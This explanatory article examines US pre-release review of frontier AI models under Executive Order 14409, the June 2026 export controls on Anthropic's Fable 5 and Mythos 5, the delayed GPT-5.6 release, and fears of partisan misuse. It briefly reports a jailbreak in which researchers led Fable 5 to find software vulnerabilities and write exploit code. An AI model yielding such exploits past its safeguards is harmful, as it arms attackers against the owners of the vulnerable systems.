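# Could a future US administration use the review of frontier AI models for partisan ends?

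## What is frontier-model review, and what power does the US executive have?

Frontier-model review is the examination of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by a government or by testers working for it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as the strongest models from the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI. A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a few years. A pre-release review takes place before the developer makes the model available. Officials want to find out, while there is still time to prepare, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon.

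A government can test a model, advise its developer, or stop the model's release or use. Testing needs only the developer's consent, and it gives officials the results before customers and competitors have them. Officials can then tell the developer what the tests found and request a response, such as a fix or a delay, but the developer can refuse. Officials need a law to forbid a model's release or order its withdrawal, and to punish a company that disobeys.

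Under licensing, the most complete form of the power to stop, nobody may legally release a product without government permission. In American drug law, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so an official's failure to act has the same effect as refusing. Car manufacturers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles. The government sets standards, runs crash tests and publishes the results, but it does not approve each new car before it goes on sale.

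If refusing official advice would hurt a company too much, it may wait for a permission that no law requires. This is called de facto licensing, and by October 2026 Conner (2026) was applying the phrase to the American system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare.

### The testing centre

The civilian office that tests frontier models for the federal government has had three names in three years. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the Biden administration announced on 1 November 2023 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, would set up a US AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and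 Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that innovators had for far too long suffered "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security".

The office's third name reflects a change in official vocabulary. The president made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI on 29 September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the office CAISSI in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same tasks as Lutnick did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations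 of dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assesses foreign models, and argues against foreign rules that would burden American firms. The list includes no power to block a model's release.

Some developers were giving the government early access to their models before any presidential order invited them to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let NIST see major new models before and after release. It adds that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers. On 5 May 2026, the administration announced similar agreements with several leading companies, according to the accounting firm EY.

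The office is small for its job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The office had no permanent head at the time. Two former officials told the reporter that the administration had recently asked the office's staff to report informally to a White House office.

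### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The executive order that followed was a response to fears that products from companies such as Anthropic could be used to launch devastating cyberattacks if they fell into the wrong hands, according to *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026). *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the order as a notable departure for a president who had previously resisted proposals that might slow the industry.

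Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the three-page order concerns the defence of government and private computer networks. Section 3 covers the review of models.

As the first step in review, the president's order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of what an AI model can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, the country's signals-intelligence agency, then sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The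 director does not have to consult the Commerce Department or NIST on the threshold, although both have a consulting role in that section of the order as a whole. CAISI does not appear in the order under any of its names.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the benchmark is classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it typically can when a federal agency sets a standard. The threshold also concerns only cyber capability, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Unless the NSA director raises the threshold, it will cover more models each year as they improve, including some far behind the frontier.

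A developer may then ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get access before general release. The officials' access is subject to terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before general release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) loosely describes the arrangement as a month of access before publication, but 30 days is the maximum, and the period ends when the partners receive the model.

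The government and the developer choose the partners together. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere in the order the president mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such tools. By helping to choose the partners, officials go beyond reviewing and advising, and influence who gets a powerful product first. Ropes & Gray warns that the choice could have significant competitive implications and might create a tier of favoured companies. The order sets no criteria for the choice beyond the stated aim, and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the government and the developer.

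Section 3 also has no provision for a model that alarms its testers, no deadline for officials to report back to the developer, and no appeal process. The detailed framework that officials drew up under the order may cover some of this, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised it in August and did not make it public.

Under clause 3(c), which closes the section, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this the most important clause because it ruled out an "FDA for AI", an idea that had circulated in Washington for weeks. The article also points out that the section nonetheless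 lays the groundwork for a compulsory regime by creating a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Clause 3(c) is weaker than it looks, because it only governs how section 3 is read and takes no power away from anyone. Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws, so officials can still use any other power they have to stop a model, such as the export controls the government turned to in June 2026. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that private parties can enforce in court. A developer that believed the voluntary review had become compulsory could not sue for breach of clause 3(c) and would need a claim under another law.

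### The draft that Trump did not sign

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft hours before the ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* has the full text. The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the signed order and found two notable differences, both in section 3. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model, while the signed order gives it up to 30; some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also includes the secretary of commerce in the consultations, while the draft bypassed the secretary and named the director of NIST.

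Clause 3(c) is identical in the draft and the final order, so the draft was no less voluntary on paper than the order that replaced it. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly told him the night before that the draft would hinder that lead and that a voluntary framework would someday become mandatory. The final order's shorter window partly addressed the complaint about delay, but not the fear that the framework would become mandatory. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document.

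### Orders, rules and statutes

How much this text can bind a later government depends on what kind of law it is. An executive order is a directive from the president to officials of the executive branch. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that it cites the authority on which the president relies. Order 14409 is addressed to the NSA and the Treasury, and Anthropic has no duty to obey it. A president cannot use an order to create a power over private companies that neither the Constitution nor Congress has granted. Trump cited no particular statute for this order, only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general. His successor can revoke or rewrite it by signing a new order, as Trump did when he revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on the day he returned to office.

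Agencies make rules under powers that Congress has given them, and unlike an executive order, a rule can bind private companies directly. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. To repeal a rule, a later administration must usually go through the same steps and, if sued, convince a court that its reasons are sound. That can easily take a year or more. Congress can also cancel a rule by passing a law.

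A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. A later president can't revoke it alone, so it stands until Congress repeals it or a court finds it unconstitutional. A general licensing requirement for AI models would almost certainly take a statute. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release. At least one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of some models before deployment.

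Frontier-model review in the United States therefore rests on an executive order, an unpublished framework and voluntary agreements, all of which a new president could quickly abolish. The same president could instead keep the benchmark and the early access, delete clause 3(c), and have officials pick different trusted partners, all without a vote in Congress. Deleting the clause would remove the executive's only promise not to interpret section 3 as granting a licensing power, though it would not itself create that power.

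Biden's officials founded the AI Safety Institute, and within two years it answered to a commerce secretary who spoke of censorship and dropped the word "safety" from its name. The Trump administration has since expanded officials' power over frontier models, giving them earlier knowledge of the models and a say in who receives them first. That power will pass to another president, from either party, by January 2029 at the latest. It is an open question how a government that its designers did not choose would use it.

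## How did a voluntary review come to decide which models are released?

The Commerce Department forced two of the world's most capable AI models off the market ten days after President Trump signed Order 14409 and seven weeks before officials finished the framework the order called for. The department used export-control law rather than the voluntary review, which barely existed yet. Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries.

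Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that defend computer networks. Fable 5 was for everyone else, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with hacking. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government did not object.

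### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found in Fable 5, meaning a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called too. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" it did not describe. Anthropic left them up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

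Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

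Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, a site on national-security law, reports that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or weights, the numbers that training produces. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had no such power.

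Commerce also acted without the other departments that review ordinary export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). A single cabinet secretary could therefore take a product off the market within hours.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was, but the general worry had a basis. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds the possibility that China could copy the model by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation.

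The evidence about this jailbreak was much thinner. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

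The administration objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks also denied that the controls had any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

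On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and it returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISSI, then called CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the Commerce Department acted because of a weakness in safeguards that its own testers considered strong.

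Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out the conditions Lutnick attached. Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick gave no criteria for that decision and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside government testers, and supply computing power for government research. It had been cooperating on pre-release tests for nearly two years, but until June it had done so without the risk that Commerce would reimpose a licence requirement.

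### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

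OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected users. It told the government which partners were taking part. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It had accepted the arrangement as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

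CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had given the company a "green light" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026), so outsiders know that government review altered the product or its release, but not how.

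### Why a request became hard to refuse

OpenAI could lawfully have launched on its own schedule, but a developer in that position has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm and likelihood of a government reprisal. Before 12 June, a developer could reasonably have put that likelihood near zero. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the controls on Anthropic as the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model. From then on, every developer knew that officials would use these powers, that they could do so within a day, and that nobody could predict how long the ban would last, so a two-week delay looks minor by comparison.

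Officials do not have to repeat the threat, or even intend one, for this to work. They also don't need a strong legal case, because the developer loses its customers on the first evening, before a court could decide a lawsuit. The power they use can also be unrelated to what they request. Congress passed export controls to govern what leaves the country, but their use against Anthropic gave OpenAI a reason to accept limits on which Americans could have GPT-5.6.

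Kessler himself linked the voluntary review to the controls. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that companies tempted to ignore the June order now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, according to S&P Global. This is better evidence than the many anonymous remarks about pressure because it comes from the official in charge of the controls.

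It is less clear how much fear of controls influenced OpenAI. Axios reports that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable went offline. Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to selected organisations in April, before any government request, so a cautious developer might already choose a staggered release. But Altman called OpenAI's limited preview "bad news" when he announced it, and said the company had been planning an open launch. The government's request changed that plan, though OpenAI may have agreed partly to keep good relations, or because it shared some of the concern.

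The order itself also gave developers milder incentives to take part. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that a developer that stays out cannot learn whether its model is covered and gets no say over the trusted partners. Reddy also considers the possibility that a developer declines, betting that the government will not escalate. The events of June made that a much worse bet, particularly for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have to price in the chance that officials would switch off its main product again.

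A developer that wanted to refuse would not know which part of the government it was refusing. Two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, a Commerce Department centre ran the tests, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had approved the model. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks who would have the final say if the testers and the developer still disagreed after 30 days.

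### The unpublished framework

The framework could have answered such questions, but the public has never seen it. Officials completed it by the order's deadline and presented it to a group of technology companies at the White House on 4 August. Companies had edited an earlier draft, but officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final document. The companies have since been relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

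Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models, whose weights are kept private by their developers, when the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download. It also doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or include a process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that an advanced model causes before its release.

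Without the text, outsiders cannot check several things that bear on whether officials treat companies alike:

- They cannot tell which models the review covers, because the leaked definition is too vague to apply.
- They do not know the criteria, meaning what testers must find before officials ask for a delay, and what a developer must fix before they are satisfied.
- They have no list of the trusted partners. Fortune (2026) notes that even much of the industry does not know who gets early access, so a company left off the list could not show that a rival had received better treatment.
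- They do not know whether a developer or a rejected partner can appeal, or to whom.

Secrecy also affects developers who were not briefed. Semafor reported concern in the industry that they might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Established developers with staff in Washington can learn the rules by asking, which gives them an advantage over newcomers even if no official intends it.

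Protect Democracy, a group that sues over what it regards as abuses of executive power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI. It wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would take effect before the court decides the case. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner was asking, among other things, whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

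### Is this de facto licensing?

Critics on the left and the right both call the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner makes the fullest case for that name in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the government set the standards a model must meet, decide who gets it early and determine when the public can have it. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

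Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had reached much the same view by 26 June. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. The OpenAI case was decisive for the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Until then, Anthropic might have been singled out for special treatment, but in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Lee reads the limits on GPT-5.6 as a sign of policy for the whole industry.

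The White House rejects the description. An official told Axios in July that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The official pointed to the order's clause 3(c), which disclaims any mandatory licensing. According to an article in Just Security, the courts would quickly have stopped any permit system not authorized by statute.

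These replies are right that no law requires permission, but the term "de facto" already implies that. The White House denial is hard to believe as a description of what happened. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI said that it had received a green light. In June, an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. The security concern was real, but it does not count against the label either, since governments license drugs and nuclear plants because they are dangerous.

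A better objection is that "de facto licensing" overstates the evidence. The label does not quite fit Anthropic, which received a formal legal order with penalties attached. It fits GPT-5.6 better, because OpenAI wanted to launch the model and no law prevented it, but the company waited until officials were satisfied. However, these cases involve two developers in a single month, before the framework existed, so they cannot show how officials treated the models that came after it. The framework also excludes open models, and in June the administration did not regard models weaker than Mythos as national security threats. It is safer to say that the strongest closed models were subject to de facto licensing in the summer of 2026.

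Calling the review a licensing system may also make it sound better than it is. A drug company that applies for a licence knows what it has to prove and can contest a refusal. Anthropic had neither advantage in June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the night it shut the models down, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical grounds.

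## Who fears partisan use, and what is their argument?

Critics of the review are divided over Anthropic's request for a process set out in statute. Some want Congress to write one because they think clear rules would restrain a president. Others would rather Congress not create any formal power over AI models, because they expect some future president to abuse it. These critics fear different presidents, but their reasons overlap a good deal.

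### Sacks and a Democratic AI department

On 7 November 2026, four days after the midterm elections, David Sacks predicted on the All-In podcast that Democrats would create a federal AI department that would use its approval process to police "disinformation". He made a similar case that month at a conference in Austin. *The Federal Dept of AI?* (Sundance, 2026) includes the talk's published description, which says that a department with a say over each release would hold the country back and invite "government pressure on what AI can say". Sundance, who writes for a conservative blog, likens such pressure to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over misinformation, and predicts a "comprehensive takeover of all information".

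The narrower claim in the description is easier to defend, because a company that needs a department's approval to sell its product will hesitate to argue when the department's officials complain about the product's answers.

Sacks's department is still some way off. The present review tests only cyber capability and is voluntary on paper, so the government would have to make approval compulsory and then add a test of what models say. Making approval compulsory would almost certainly need a statute. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) points out that heavy-handed AI legislation would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch. Unless Trump signs such a law or Congress overrides him, Sacks's prediction cannot come true before January 2029.

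Republicans, rather than Democrats, might create the department. Earlier in 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which advanced models would have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House later softened that position, according to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. In September, negotiators in a Republican-controlled Senate wanted a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The fear applies whoever creates the department, because even if Republicans created an approval power in good faith, a Democratic president could then use it as Sacks predicts.

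His warning is more than a partisan complaint, since he also objected to Trump's own draft order in May, when a Republican would have run the review. Before that, he worried about industry capture, in which companies talk up a danger to get rules that suit them. He had accused a "doomer industrial complex" of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026). His November prediction is about political capture, in which the party in government controls the regulator.

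Sacks is less consistent about powers presidents already hold. In June he reluctantly defended the export controls on Anthropic as necessary. In 2029, a Democratic commerce secretary could cite national security and send the same letter to a company whose chatbot the administration disliked.

### The Center for American Progress and the present administration

Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress is mainly about the current president. Conner writes that because the rules are secret, the administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, but not the Democratic National Committee, and give it the latest models before an election. He also imagines the president holding back one company's model while a competitor in which the president or his family has invested releases its own. Conner calls the party-committee case hypothetical and gives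 no evidence that either scenario has happened.

In the party-committee example, an official would have a respectable reason for admitting either committee. One stated purpose of early access is to help defend important computer networks, and Russian intelligence officers broke into the Democratic committee's systems in 2016. Because no list of partners is published, the committee left out might never learn that its rival had access. The order has the government and the developer choose the partners together, so a partisan choice would need the developer's agreement, though after June a developer might hesitate to refuse.

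Conner also finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says as a condition of release. Before the order existed, other critics worried that the administration would refuse to release models it considered "woke" or use its position to extract other favours, as Platformer reported in May. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, asks readers to imagine an AI version of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, under its Trump-appointed head, Brendan Carr. He thinks some of this worry is warranted but still welcomes the administration's new interest in safety. Protect Democracy, which is suing for the unpublished framework, shares the critics' concern. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) presents the suit as one about possible manipulation and corruption.

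The fear about "woke" models and Sacks's fear about "disinformation" are the same fear about opposite parties. In both scenarios, officials add a political test to a security test, using a label vague enough to cover ordinary opinion. Anyone who finds one fear plausible has little reason to dismiss the other on principle, though the two administrations' records may differ.

Conner's evidence comes from Trump's record, including the long dispute with Anthropic, but his remedy would apply to "this president, or any president". He accepts that the executive may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict such a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. If Congress acted soon, it would be giving that power to a president Conner regards as vengeful, and relying on those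 conditions to prevent abuse.

### Critics who would distrust any president

Loesel (2026) wrote *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, in May, when the order was still a rumour. He grants that Trump's officials may have a narrow and justifiable aim, but worries about their successors. He argues that a chokepoint built with good intentions will become "a tool of political power for the administration that inherits it tomorrow".

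Loesel expects the abuse to develop gradually. Officials might begin by asking a developer to show that its model will not help build a cyber weapon. A few years later, under another administration, they might ask it to show that the model produces nothing they consider harmful, or to explain why it disagrees with federal policy. Each request would resemble the one before, and the developer would comply for the same reason each time, because the government could block its revenue.

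Loesel's example is China. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. The next year it required security assessments for public generative AI services, and according to Loesel, regulators came to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model conformed to "core socialist values". The example shows how a registration requirement can turn into control over a product's output. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where courts can rule against the government and the opposition can win elections. The Chinese Communist Party also stayed in power throughout, so the example cannot show what happens when such a system passes from one party to another.

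Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objects to any requirement that companies get government permission to release their models. Once a company needs permission, he writes, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". His example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which the company refused to open its models to "all lawful use" and the administration tried to designate it a supply-chain risk. He says the dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up every commercial release of Anthropic's frontier models.

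In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute expects an AI regulator to punish companies that are out of favour. He says the FDA has been able to impose extra reviews on drugs for clearly political reasons. He thinks the danger is greater with AI because people use it to write, argue and make pictures, which gives politicians more reason to care what it produces.

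None of these three writers wants the government to stop testing models. Loesel and Castro both support voluntary evaluation by the Commerce Department's testing centre, and Castro would give the centre more money. In May, Loesel could still argue that this would give the administration the safety benefits without the leverage. The events of June weakened that proposal because OpenAI's tests were also voluntary, and testing stays voluntary only if officials have no way to punish a refusal.

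### The argument as a set of premises

Sacks, Conner and the think-tank critics would agree on few examples, but they are making much the same argument:

1. Review gives officials discretion over something valuable.
2. The people who hold that discretion will change.
3. Sooner or later, one of them will want to misuse it.
4. The existing checks will not stop that person in time.
5. So the government should not have this power, or Congress should bind it.

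Few dispute that the discretion is valuable. Conner stresses the value of early access, while Loesel and Castro stress the value of being allowed to sell. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) reports that within a day of the June order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to engage "proactively" with agencies and position themselves to become trusted partners. The same article adds that a favoured group could in principle keep a covered model to itself indefinitely.

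Loesel relies most on the change of president that the Constitution guarantees by January 2029. His account also shows that policy can change without an election. Trump had called the testing requirement in Biden's order one of his predecessor's most "radical practices", yet sixteen months after he revoked that order, his officials were discussing a review that Loesel thought more intrusive. A developer that agrees to a review because it trusts the people in charge is therefore taking a risk even if those people stay in office.

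Sacks and Conner focus on the motive for misuse, and each has a particular party in mind, but the argument can hold even if both are wrong about that party. Suppose each administration has a one-in-five chance of wanting to misuse the power, and the chances are independent. Over four administrations, the chance that at least one will want to is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the calculation shows why someone who trusts most politicians can still accept the premise about motive, provided the power lasts that long.

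It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether an official who tightens control is acting out of fear, vindictiveness or both. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that once the danger from AI is visible enough, people in power will want developers to ask "for permission rather than forgiveness", whatever they used to believe about liberty. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of the centre-left think tank Third Way asks whether a phone call about a jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says had similar capabilities to Fable 5, would have produced the same order. Outsiders cannot answer, because Commerce published no standard that it could have applied to both models. Sexton adds that politicised review could also let a friendly company's dangerous model through, depriving the public of the safety that review was supposed to provide.

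The Cato Institute mainly argues that existing checks are weak. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published the day after the export controls, Frazier (2026) judged them against the old requirements that people can know the rules, that the rules come before the conduct, that officials act only where they have clear authority, and that like cases get like treatment. He thought the government had failed, or may have failed, each one, because the public learned of the controls from Anthropic, nobody in the industry had expected them, their legal basis was questionable, and other companies with capable models had received no such letter. In October, Londoño (2026) wrote in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits.

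Checks inside the government have weakened as well. The Brennan Center reports that the NSA, whose director decides which models the review covers, had its leadership purged for political reasons in 2025. Career staff can't overrule a president, but they can object, keep records and tell Congress. They are less likely to do so when they have just watched colleagues lose their jobs. Courts may also act too late, since a ban like the one in June does its damage before they can rule.

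Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if misuse would do more harm than the review prevents. The critics disagree about this more than about anything else. Sacks told CBS News in September that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). If he is right, the country loses little by having no review. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he would rely on product liability to discipline developers. Castro takes the cyber danger seriously but doubts that holding back American models would reduce it much, since foreign developers will release capable open ones anyway. Conner and Sexton think that some models could do catastrophic harm, so they consider it too dangerous to have no power to stop a model. The only option left to them is to limit how the government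 can use that power.

Without such a claim, the argument would also count against tax audits, merger reviews and drug approvals, which all give changing officials discretion over valuable things. Americans have kept these powers and constrained them with procedure, with mixed success. Londoño criticises the FDA's politics, but also says that it is an established process that has to decide on technical grounds and offers due process. To justify abolishing the review of AI models, a critic has to explain why procedure would fail for AI in particular. The best available reasons are that the industry moves quickly and that its product is close to speech.

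### Would refusing a review remove the risk?

A vindictive president can already hurt an AI company, even if Congress never creates a formal review. The president controls exports, can direct officials to investigate, and heads a government that is among the industry's largest potential customers.

Sexton builds his case for mandatory vetting on this point. He says his aim is not to hand the government "a standing veto over which models reach the market", and adds, "That is already the status quo." He argues that Congress can no longer choose whether presidents have leverage over releases, only whether they use it under a statute, with evidence and published reasons, or by letter and telephone.

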